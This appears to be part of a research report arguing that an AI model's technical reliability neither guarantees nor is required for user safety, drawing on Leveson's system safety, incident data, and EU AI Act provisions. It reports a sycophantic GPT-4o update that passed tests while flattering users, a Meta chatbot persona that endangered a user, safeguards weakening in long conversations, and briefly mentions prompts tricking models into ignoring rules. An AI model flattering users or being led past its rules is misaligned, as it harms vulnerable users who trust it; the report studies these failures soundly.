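Kempermann and colleagues found that the same answer could be safe for one user and unsafe for another, a difference that testing the model alone could not have revealed. Engineers met this problem in spacecraft and chemical plants long before chatbots. The best-known account is by Nancy Leveson, an American engineer and a pioneer of system safety, the field that Fearnley and colleagues want to extend to psychological harm.

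### Leveson's thesis

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) writes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." She uses "reliability" in the usual engineering sense and defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. Her claim is meant to replace the assumption, held by many engineers, that accidents happen because something breaks and that more reliable parts must therefore make a machine safer.

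On these definitions, a thing fails only if it doesn't meet a requirement that someone has stated or assumed. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes haven't failed, because nobody required them to stop a car in that distance.

Leveson's main example of a reliable but unsafe system is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. Its landing legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and which engineers expected. The onboard software was programmed to treat such signals as a sign of landing, because its programmers had learned that this was what they indicated, so it shut down the engines too early. Both the legs and the software met their requirements, and more reliable software would still have shut down the engines. The designers had not worked out how the two would interact, and Leveson calls the result a *component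 interaction accident*.

Leveson counts the loss of the lander as an accident because her definition includes equipment and missions, but user safety is about people, and the lander carried none. Her example with passengers is less clear-cut, because one person plainly did fail. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. But a sister ship had once crossed safely with its doors open. On the *Herald*, the captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light, the ship was moving fast in shallow water, and the undivided car deck let the water run to one side. In Leveson's reading, the people responsible for the ship, the harbour and the timetable each made sensible decisions based on what they knew, without seeing how those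 decisions would combine.

It is easier to accept the other half of the thesis, that a system can be safe without being reliable. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, borrows Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous, so a tank with a valve and thinner, less reliable walls can be safer. People can also be unreliable and safe. Operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure, and according to Leveson, those at Three Mile Island contributed to one by following their instructions.

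A whole system, like a component, can be reliable and still unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals without interruption while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood. The plant does what its owners built it to do, but it violates a safety constraint on how it may do so, and measuring reliability only by output won't reveal the violation. This matters for AI because technical safety is also a property of a whole system. Testing the whole system catches bad interactions between its parts, but it doesn't catch a constraint that nobody wrote down.

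### Dobbe's application to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this thesis to models that predict where crime will occur. Developers can measure bias in such a model's outputs and correct for it. But police officers decide how to use the predictions, and if they already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will keep making more arrests there. Those arrests then become training data for the next model. A developer who examined only the model could certify it as fair while the policing stayed discriminatory.

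The second application was a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by 96 experts that appeared in January 2025. It defined the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs, and its definition of a system covered models, filters and interfaces but not the user. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects that this reduces safety to the reliability of a model's outputs. He gives an example for each half of Leveson's thesis:

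- Facial recognition has become more accurate and reliable, and in malicious hands that makes it better at singling out and marginalising people. High reliability is therefore not sufficient for safety.
- Aviation uses AI models to predict the weather, and they are sometimes wrong. Crews can usually cope because real-time measurements update the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes. High reliability is therefore not necessary.

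In the facial recognition example, the system endangers other people, not the operator who abuses it. The example therefore supports Leveson's claim about safety in general but has no bearing on user safety in the strict sense. The weather example is sound, but it gives makers of consumer products little reason to accept low reliability. An unreliable forecast is tolerable because a trained professional with a second source of information can prevent its errors from causing an accident. Somebody asking a chatbot about chest pain at night usually has no such protection. Dobbe says it is often unrealistic to expect lay users to notice a malfunction, and that those who develop and deploy the system have a duty to prevent the resulting harm. High reliability is therefore unnecessary only where somebody has built another safeguard that catches the errors.

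Dobbe ends with the stronger claim that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because safety goals make sense only in a context of use and a general-purpose model has no particular context. His premises don't support this conclusion. ChatGPT has many contexts of use, and its maker can study the common and the dangerous ones. The number of contexts makes assessment laborious and incomplete, as it does for kitchen knives and aspirin.

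### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that safety is a property of people, machines and surroundings taken together. This is nearly true by definition, since the risk to people depends on who is near a machine and what they do with it.

The second is that robustness, accuracy and similar properties belong to one part of a system. A tester can establish them with the model, a set of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, include robustness to altered inputs and benchmark scores for fairness, safety and alignment in this class. (AUC, the "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They consider these properties necessary for responsible design. This doesn't contradict Leveson, because it is a weaker claim than calling them necessary for safety.

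The argument depends mainly on the third premise, that the same part can belong to a safe whole and to an unsafe one. Kroll and colleagues give an example from aviation. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The airliner version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. Strictly, this shows that a good safety record for one part is poor evidence about a similar part, since the two versions were not identical. Kempermann and colleagues' result supports the premise more directly, because the answers in it were identical word for word.

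Together the premises give the conclusion. Let m be the model and c the setting, which includes the users, the interface and everyone nearby. Let R(m) be anything a tester can establish from the model alone, and let S(m, c) mean that the model is safe in that setting. Suppose that for one model

**S(m, c₁) is true and S(m, c₂) is false.**

The model is the same in both settings, so R(m) is also the same and cannot show which setting is dangerous. The reasoning still holds if m stands for the whole technical system, as long as the people remain in c.

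The conclusion has limits. Some parts are harmless in any plausible setting, such as a model that can only choose between two typefaces, and testing such a part is enough to show that it is safe. Evidence about a model is also much more informative when somebody fixes the setting, as a hospital does when it allows only trained radiologists to use a tool. Testing can also help while a product is running. *Safety* describes a robustness check in which the system tries slight variations of each input and, if the model's answer changes, hands the decision to a backup or a person. Robustness contributes to safety here only because the rest of the system acts on the result. The check often takes as much computation as several thousand ordinary predictions.

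Probability shows how much technical work can achieve. Any harm happens either with a technical failure or without one, so

**P(harm) = P(failure) × P(harm | failure) + P(no failure) × P(harm | no failure).**

Suppose a hypothetical chatbot holds 100 million conversations a month. It departs from its specification in one conversation in a thousand, and one in ten thousand of those failures hurts the user, so failures hurt 10 people a month. One in a million of the conversations that meet the specification also hurts the user, which adds about 100 people. Eliminating every failure would spare only 10 of the 110. If half of all failures hurt the user, eliminating them would spare about 50,000 people and still leave about 100 hurt. How much technical safety contributes to user safety therefore depends on the probability that a failure hurts the user and the probability that a conversation that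 meets the specification does. No test of the model measures these probabilities, and for most AI products nobody has published either.

### Testing the claim on real cases

To show that neither kind of safety guarantees the other, we need only one real case of a system that worked as designed but endangered its users, and one of a system that malfunctioned without endangering them.

| | Users at no intolerable risk | Users at risk |
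|---|---|---|
| System passed its tests or worked as designed | What everyone is aiming for | The GPT-4o update of April 2025; Tesla's Autopilot, recalled in December 2023 |
| System malfunctioned | Teslas that braked with nothing ahead; the Arkansas home-care algorithm, which harmed people other than its users | ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations |

*Autopilot.* Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adapts to traffic, and it requires constant supervision by the driver. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) covers 2,031,220 cars and estimates that 100% of them have the defect. A bad batch of parts would normally affect only some of the cars. Every car had this defect because it lay in the design. Tesla described the system's controls as possibly "insufficient to prevent driver misuse", in words that NHTSA's *RQ24009 Open Resume* quotes. (NHTSA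 is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator of vehicle safety.)

When NHTSA closed its investigation, it blamed a mismatch between a weak system for keeping drivers engaged and a permissive Autopilot. Its *EA22002 Close Resume* lists at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports the investigators' crash counts by type. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering, and in 145 it left a road with poor grip.

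Whether a car that drives into an obstacle has malfunctioned depends on its specification. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the Tesla's automation "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck" crossing its path. A system that misses something it was not designed to detect still meets its specification. As Dobbe's 2022 chapter recounts, the board also found that the design allowed drivers to rely on the automation too much. The poor-grip crashes look more like ordinary failures of robustness, so Autopilot does not belong wholly in one cell. According to AutoInformed, Tesla agreed to the recall "while not concurring" with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA later opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate.

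A sycophantic update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests before the company withdrew it. OpenAI's explanation resembles the one for the Mars lander's failure. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, of the model's memory of users and of fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the training signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, whereas an assistant that encourages impulsive decisions is dangerous mostly to the people who trust it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

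The update is a weaker example than Autopilot because the model passed its tests but broke OpenAI's written rule against sycophancy, and because OpenAI describes a risk to users' mental health but documents no injuries.

*Sudden braking.* Tesla's cars also provide an example of the opposite case. Drivers complained that, with driver assistance on, their cars slowed abruptly at speed when there was nothing ahead in the lane. No specification requires that. NHTSA investigated and closed the case, and its *PE22002 Close Resume* cites "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" among its reasons. The regulator added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed, so the evidence is only that a malfunction had not been shown to do much harm. Yet the same regulator pressed for a recall of two million cars over a feature that worked largely as designed.

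A malfunction can also harm people other than the system's users. Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive, based on a health questionnaire. Many recipients lost hours although their health had not changed. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, reports that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The officials who used the algorithm were never in danger from it, so a requirement that protects only users would not have covered this case.

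The two properties are still related. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. In other cases, a filter rated a message as less serious than it was and let it through. These are technical failures, and the person most exposed to them is a user in crisis in a long conversation.

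Here, making the system more robust directly protects users, and the problem has since been partly fixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 750,000 people a week based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring. The failure rate should be well below that of the hard test cases in ordinary use, but even one failure per thousand of these people would mean 750 a week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%, but didn't give the starting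 level. It still called recognizing slowly emerging risk a "difficult, long-term challenge".

### What 200 incidents add

A few cases can refute a guarantee, but they can't show how often harm comes without a technical failure. That can be roughly estimated from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 reported harms and near misses. Hoffmann, a researcher at CSET, derived six "mechanisms of harm" from earlier work on more than 200 of its incidents, then checked them on a new random sample of 200. The last column of the table below applies this report's definition of technical safety.

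| Mechanism | Example | Technical failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent | No |
| Misuse | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to spread hate | Only if the system should have refused |
| Attack | A prompt tricks a model into ignoring its rules | Yes |
| AI failure | Arkansas's home-care algorithm | Usually |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers accept a voice-matching tool's false alarms | Often in part |
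| Integration harm | A gunshot detector slows the police response to other emergencies | No |

A voice-matching tool was supposed to catch people who took an English test on behalf of visa applicants in Britain. Over three years it flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which is implausibly high. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, yet they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government then cancelled thousands of visas. The software was evidently broken, and the human review that should have contained the error failed to do so.

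Integration harm is the mechanism closest to Leveson's chemical plant. Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunfire. For six years, its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, doubling the number of such dispatches. Officers therefore took longer to reach people who had called the emergency number, and they were less likely to make an arrest. These effects could have occurred even if the microphones made no mistakes.

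Hoffmann linked 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample to AI failure, by far the most common mechanism. In 48 cases there was too little information to tell harm by design from misuse. An incident could have several mechanisms, so the counts overlap.

Technical failure was the largest single source of reported harm, accounting for 89 incidents, which is evidence against dismissing technical work. But Hoffmann found no AI failure in the other 111 incidents, more than half. Preventing every technical failure, with nothing else changed, would therefore have eliminated at most 44.5% of the incidents. Allowing for sampling error alone, that share could be anywhere from about 38% to 51%.

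The boundary between the groups is also imprecise. Hoffmann counts biased output as a failure even where the specification allowed it, so the 89 cases include some that aren't technical failures in the sense used here. They also leave out successful attacks, which are technical failures in this sense but have their own category. The numbers therefore support no estimate more precise than "about half", and they don't show how many of the victims were users.

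The database relies on journalists, who prefer dramatic stories, so it probably under-represents quiet integration harms. Because it collects only harms and near misses, it can show what share of harms involved a failure, but not what share of failures led to harm. Testing whether reliability is necessary would require the second figure, but nobody keeps a record of the times a model was wrong and a nurse, a pilot or a relief valve prevented harm.

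The textbook chapter *Safety* proposes measuring this within a single product by having developers deliberately insert wrong predictions while the system is running and check whether the rest of it handles them. This is sensible in a warehouse, but trying it on real users of a chatbot for people in distress would be unethical. Testers would have to rely on simulated conversations instead and would learn less.

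### When the model is nearly the whole product

Leveson's examples are physical systems with legs, engines, valves and crews. A chatbot is a text box with a model behind it, so testing the model might seem almost the same as testing the product.

This objection has considerable merit. In a single exchange with a chatbot, the hazard is the text the model writes. Testing the model's answers is therefore a much better guide to the chatbot's safety than testing a car's brakes is to the safety of a journey. OpenAI's response to sycophancy also fits the objection, since the company fixed the problem by replacing the model.

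Kroll and colleagues reply that a large model only looks like one component. Training has combined a vast range of inputs, functions and human choices in it, and these still interact even though they are in one file. This is a fair warning about complexity, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, since someone could accept it and simply test the model more thoroughly. The better reply is that the user and much of what protects the user are outside the model.

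OpenAI says ChatGPT's protections include classifiers that block certain answers, stricter rules for minors and logged-out users, crisis lines that differ by country, and prompts to take a break. ChatGPT also sends some sensitive conversations to a different model. A test of the model alone covers none of these protections.

The work OpenAI published in May 2026 shows this more clearly because it deals with danger that no single conversation reveals. Somebody may hint at suicide on Monday and ask an innocent-looking question about medicines on Thursday. A model that sees only Thursday's conversation may answer correctly and still do harm, so even a perfect score on isolated conversations would be worth little for this kind of danger. OpenAI had a second model write short notes about serious warning signs, which were kept for a limited time and shown to ChatGPT when relevant. In test cases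 about suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% with the model then in use.

The objection therefore leaves a large role for model testing where the danger is visible in one answer and is the same for nearly everyone, as with instructions for self-harm. It leaves a much smaller role where the danger depends on the person or builds up over weeks. Companion chatbots are a difficult case because, although they are technically among the simplest AI products, they encourage the long, personal use in which tests of single answers reveal least.

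### Whether alignment closes the gap

Leveson wrote about machines that carry out fixed functions. An AI model may be different, because its developers can train it to take outcomes into account. If technical safety includes alignment, and an aligned model protects its user, then a model that works as intended will also keep its users safe.

The GPT-4o episode supports this objection. A model that had followed OpenAI's written specification would not have put users at risk in this way. The update was a technical failure when judged by that document rather than by the tests, so it belongs one row lower in the table, with the long conversations. Better alignment would probably prevent many harms of this type, including in situations that no tester had thought of and that a list of forbidden outputs therefore cannot cover.

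In the Autopilot case, the danger came from a driver who stopped watching the road. Giving the steering software better goals would not have made the driver pay attention, unless its designers had also given it a way to detect that the driver wasn't looking.

Whether alignment protects a chatbot's user depends largely on whose intentions the chatbot is aligned with. The Meta persona that invited Thongbue Wongbandue to New York appears to have stayed within its maker's standards, so closer alignment with Meta would not have helped him. A model that aims at the user's own good still has to know enough to act on that aim. Even a kind adviser would have given dangerous dieting advice to Aisha Thompson, the fictional 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, if it knew nothing of her illness.

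A defender can account for these cases by calling a model aligned only if it never causes its user intolerable harm in real use, but this changes what "aligned" means. Testing the model alone would no longer show whether it was aligned. Testers would have to assess user safety by studying who uses the product, what they believe about it and what happens to them afterwards.

Even then, somebody has to decide what a good answer is. When OpenAI had clinicians judge responses to conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Developers also keep discovering new requirements. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models only in October 2025, almost three years after people began confiding in ChatGPT.

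## How principles, laws and definitions merge the two

OpenAI chose on its own to test for emotional reliance. Other requirements come from international principles, standards and laws, whose drafters have to decide what "safety" covers. Two familiar cases help to compare their decisions. Meta's persona endangered Thongbue Wongbandue while apparently working as designed, whereas OpenAI's goblins were a malfunction that hurt nobody.

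### One heading or two

In April 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI, one of which is "technical robustness and safety". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises this requirement as saying that systems must be resilient, secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible. They must also be safe, which here means "ensuring a fall back plan in case something goes wrong". The Commission adds that these qualities are "the only way" to minimise and prevent unintentional harm, which suggests that all such harm begins with a technical problem. The full guidelines also call for protecting people's physical and mental integrity, but they include this under "technical robustness and safety".

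The December 2018 draft by the group, known as the AI HLEG, had listed robustness and safety separately among its ten requirements. Robustness covered reliability, reproducibility, accuracy, resilience to attack and fallback plans. Safety meant that a system would "do what it is supposed to do" and would not harm its users, resources or the environment. So even the separate definition of safety combined technical safety, in its first half, with user safety, in its second. It counted only physical harm to users, although the draft's "do no harm" principle also included psychological, financial and social harm.

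The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge advised the group to keep both requirements. It argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy unless it was reliable and resilient to attack, and also safe for the people crossing it. The group received more than 500 comments on the draft and merged the two requirements anyway.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, also uses a joint heading. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions now endorse its AI principles, which it updated in 2024. Under the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, systems should "function appropriately" and not pose unreasonable safety or security risks, whether in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. A system that functions perfectly can therefore still breach the principle. The OECD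 leaves the meaning of "unreasonable" largely to existing law, such as consumer protection. Under the same heading, it also asks for measures to strengthen information integrity, a goal for society that has little to do with robustness or injured users.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, which represents national parliaments, goes furthest in merging user safety and technical safety. Its *Ethical principles* treat "robustness and safety" as resilience to cyberattacks and to failures that could damage people, organisations or the environment, or make a system's actions untraceable. This description does not cover harm that occurs without a failure or an attack.

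The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), first published in January 2023, lists "safe", "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. In the framework, a safe system is one that doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. But NIST also treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. This is hard to reconcile with Leveson's gas tank example, in which the less reliable walls can be part of the safer design.

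The international standards for software quality separate the two even more thoroughly. ISO/IEC 25010 covers product quality, the properties of the software itself. ISO/IEC 25019 covers quality in use, or what happens when particular people use the software in a particular setting. Until 2023 a single standard contained both models. When the committee split them, it added "safety" to the product characteristics. Quality in use kept "freedom from risk", which includes risks to health and life, so the property closest to user safety is not the one called "safety".

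The table shows one reading of how each text would treat the two cases.

| Text | Meta's persona: worked as designed, endangered a user | OpenAI's goblins: malfunctioned, hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|
| AI HLEG draft, 2018 | Breaches "safety", since the harm was physical | Breaches "safety" too, since the model didn't do what it was supposed to |
| European Commission summary, 2019 | Unclear, since nothing "went wrong" | Breaches the joint requirement |
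| OECD Principle 1.4 | Breaches it if the risk was unreasonable | Breaches it if goblins aren't "appropriate" |
| IPU guideline | No breach, since nothing failed | No breach, since the failure endangered nobody |
| NIST framework | Breaches "safe" | Breaches "valid and reliable" |
| ISO/IEC 25010 and 25019 | Lacks "freedom from risk" | Lacks full "functional suitability" |

A single heading can cover both user safety and technical safety, as the OECD's Principle 1.4 does. But a company told only that it has breached this principle doesn't know whether to repair its model or rethink its product.

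### Robustness in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these principles into law. It places its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks, and to stay consistent in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Makers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. They must also make each system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may include a backup or fail-safe plan, and protect it against attackers who poison its training data or feed it deceptive inputs. These are all technical safety requirements, and an engineer could check most of them without involving users.

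EU lawmakers explain their reasons in numbered paragraphs called recitals, which guide courts but create no duties. Recital 75 connects Article 15 with harm. It describes robustness as resilience to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour caused by limitations of the system or its environment, such as faults and unexpected situations, and warns that a lack of protection could affect safety. The recital treats harm as the result of something going wrong, and neither it nor the article addresses harm from a system that performs its task well.

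Article 9 fills much of that gap. It requires makers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Makers must also consider whether the system is likely to affect children or other vulnerable groups. This is close to Guide 51's idea of safety. For high-risk systems, the Act therefore separates user safety from technical safety better than recital 75 suggests, and a system could meet Article 15 in full while its maker breached Article 9.

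No maker has to comply with either article yet. Lawmakers postponed both articles when they amended the Act in July 2026, but didn't change the wording of either. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the enacted text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

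Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030. Waiting for a design change makes sense for technical safety, which depends heavily on the design, but user safety can deteriorate without a redesign because the users can change.

### What counts as a safety component

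Article 9 protects people only from high-risk systems. Whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk usually depends on whether it is a *safety component*. According to recital 20 of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI component is high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body must assess the product.

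The term "safety component" comes from machinery law. A typical example is the light curtain on a factory press, which stops the press when a hand breaks the beam. It exists to protect people, and its failure can hurt them. Under Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The original Act didn't define "safety function". Under the new Article 3(14), a component has one if "its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people or property. According to recital 7, the provider (the company that supplies the system) determines that purpose. Lawmakers wanted to stop systems from being classed as high-risk without good reason because of the old wording.

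They also added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- Under 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if its only use is in aspects of convenience, automation, quality control, service efficiency, performance optimisation or user assistance that don't relate to safety.
- Under 6(1b), a system counts as a safety component regardless of that exemption if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
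- Under 6(1c), a product doesn't meet the condition on outside assessment if it needs that assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. A smart speaker that an outside body checks only for its radio therefore doesn't become high-risk by this route, whatever its voice assistant tells people.

The new wording of the definition has applied since the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, because the chapter containing it already applied. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives a later date for the additions to Article 6, 2 August 2028, when the rules for AI in regulated products begin. The rules for safety components in water or electricity supply begin on 2 December 2027, so the new paragraphs presumably apply to those components from then.

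The resulting test is short:

**safety component = its purpose is to reduce a risk, OR its malfunction would endanger someone.**

It doesn't cover harm from correct operation. For example, a talking toy bear could have an AI "play assistant" that suggests the next game from a list of 200, all of which a child psychologist has approved. The manufacturer wants it to pick the game the child is most likely to accept. It could do this so well that some four-year-olds play until midnight, night after night, and the lack of sleep damages their health.

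Suppose an outside body has to assess the bear. The assistant's purpose is to help a child choose a game, so it has no safety function. If it breaks, the bear falls silent or suggests a dull game, which endangers nobody. Article 6(1a) supports the same conclusion because the feature is user assistance. A parent's lawyer could argue that lost sleep makes the feature safety-related. That would defeat the exemption, but the assistant still wouldn't meet the definition of a safety component, even though it is the part of the bear that harms children.

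If the manufacturer replaces the list with an open-ended chatbot, the answer probably changes. A chatbot could wrongly tell a child that a battery is fine to swallow, so its malfunction would endanger health. That would make it a safety component under Article 6(1b), and its maker would have to manage all the foreseeable risks. These include the late nights, which the law would cover only because an unrelated fault could poison the child.

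Even this result isn't certain, because the maker could argue that a chatbot malfunctions only when it stops answering, and that occasional wrong answers are normal for the technology. Few assistants will qualify if courts accept that argument, but nearly every assistant that talks freely will qualify if they reject it, despite the aim of narrowing the class. The European Parliament says the amendment means that products whose AI only assists users "will not automatically face high-risk obligations".

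The test can also classify a system correctly for the wrong reason. A malfunction in a system like Tesla's Autopilot would endanger people, so the system would count as a safety component. But Tesla recalled Autopilot because its design did too little to keep drivers attentive. In any case, the Act's detailed duties will apply to makers of cars, aircraft and now machinery through separate laws for each sector.

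Toy-safety law would still apply to the bear, as would Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age in ways that distort behaviour and cause significant harm. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) quotes this ban as covering "physical or psychological harm", but those words come from the Commission's 2021 proposal. The enacted article has "significant harm" instead, and psychological health appears only in a recital.

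### A ban that protects people who aren't users

The same regulation takes nearly the opposite approach to "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and if the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and other safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse.

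These measures might include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. In recital 12, the European Union treats them as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The assessment must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards. The measures are technical, but regulators judge them by how well they protect the people depicted.

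The main victims are usually not the users. They may never have heard of the app, and the user may want to humiliate them. A requirement that covered only user safety would therefore not protect them. A generator that fulfils every request exactly might meet its specification and still be illegal.

The provider's declared purpose largely determines whether a component has a safety function. The maker of an image generator, however, can't rely on an innocent purpose, because the ban also takes account of what people will predictably do with it. By that standard, the maker of the bear's play assistant would struggle to rely on its declared purpose, since anyone could foresee that a child might not stop playing. The rules probably differ because lawmakers wrote the ban with known victims in mind, whose lasting psychological harm is mentioned in recital 11, while they meant the new definition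 to give companies clarity.

The ban sets no threshold for how well a safeguard must work. If people make 10,000 attempts a month to undress someone and a filter stops 99% of them, 100 images still get through. The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" such images, but under the recital, a sufficient reduction in likelihood is enough. Regulators will have to decide whether such a filter meets either standard.

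### Why the two keep merging

Engineers who built light curtains had little need to distinguish between "safety" as protecting people and "safety" as making a device work, because the device existed to protect people and a fault in it endangered them. Their field, functional safety, deals with the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. The vocabulary then passed to AI products, most of which do something other than protect people, so the two meanings are no longer interchangeable. Translation adds to the confusion because German has one everyday word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and the German text of an EU law is as binding as the English one.

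Fearnley and Habli, both at the University of York, describe how the meaning of "safety" later widened. They borrow the idea of *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that terms for harm tend to expand. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The term spread "horizontally" to new settings, such as offices and the internet, and "vertically" to milder acts, such as unintentional or isolated ones. Fearnley and Habli argue that AI safety has spread horizontally from injury, property damage and environmental harm to systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically from severe trauma to everyday wellbeing.

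Fearnley and Habli think the technology drove much of the broadening of "safety", because a chatbot can hurt people in ways that a reactor's control system can't. Their examples include a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit that put bias and disruption of the labour market under safety. These examples show that broad uses exist, but not how common they have become, since Fearnley and Habli didn't count them over time. As the word's meaning widens, it becomes easier for two people to agree on "safety" while one means a hospitable society and the other means a low error rate.

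Organisations can quantify technical safety more easily than user safety. A tester can run a robustness benchmark overnight, whereas Kempermann and colleagues had to invent dozens of clients to estimate the danger of ordinary advice. Fearnley and Habli cite earlier findings that safety evaluations focus on technical matters such as data quality, model architecture and sampling, and neglect the people and institutions around a model. This supports Dobbe's complaint that AI safety is still framed in technical terms.

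The evidence on users is often weaker than it looks. Fearnley and Habli report that the mental state of more than 34.4% of participants deteriorated when they talked regularly with character-based chatbots, but the participants in that study, by Qiu and colleagues (2025), were language models playing users. Simulating users takes few resources and puts no one at risk, but it can't show how often real people are harmed.

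### Rival conceptions of AI safety

Researchers also disagree about what their field is for. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes three conceptions of AI safety. The last two columns of the table apply these conceptions to two possible research projects.

| Conception | What makes a project AI safety research | Helping users of companion apps remember that they are talking to a machine | Making an image classifier robust |
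|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | It aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Yes | Yes, if the aim is to reduce harm |
| Catastrophic | It aims to prevent catastrophes from future AI | No | Only if it helps with such systems |
| Engineering | It applies the methods of safety engineering | Yes, if it uses those methods | Yes |

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the first. They judge a concept by whether it explains what unites the field and whether it helps to reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception separates problems that belong together. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The Engineering Conception leaves out work that does not use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power.

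In their practical argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second considers only future catastrophes, and the third only engineering methods. They conclude that the first would prevent the most harm. In one sense this has to be true, because the best choice from all projects can't be worse than the best choice from some of them. But the conclusion assumes that the community can estimate the benefits of very different projects. If those estimates are poor, specialists who stick to one kind of harm might do better. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also address a related worry that work on catastrophes would lose out. They say it would keep its priority wherever it deserved it.

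Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote several definitions to show that researchers already accept the Safety Conception, at least in words. Two of them, however, concern only unintended behavior. An influential 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues set out to reduce "unintended and harmful behavior", and CSET refers to the causes of "unintended behavior". Neither definition clearly covers Meta's persona, which seems to have behaved as its maker intended. People who believe their field is about harm can thus define it in terms of malfunction without noticing the difference.

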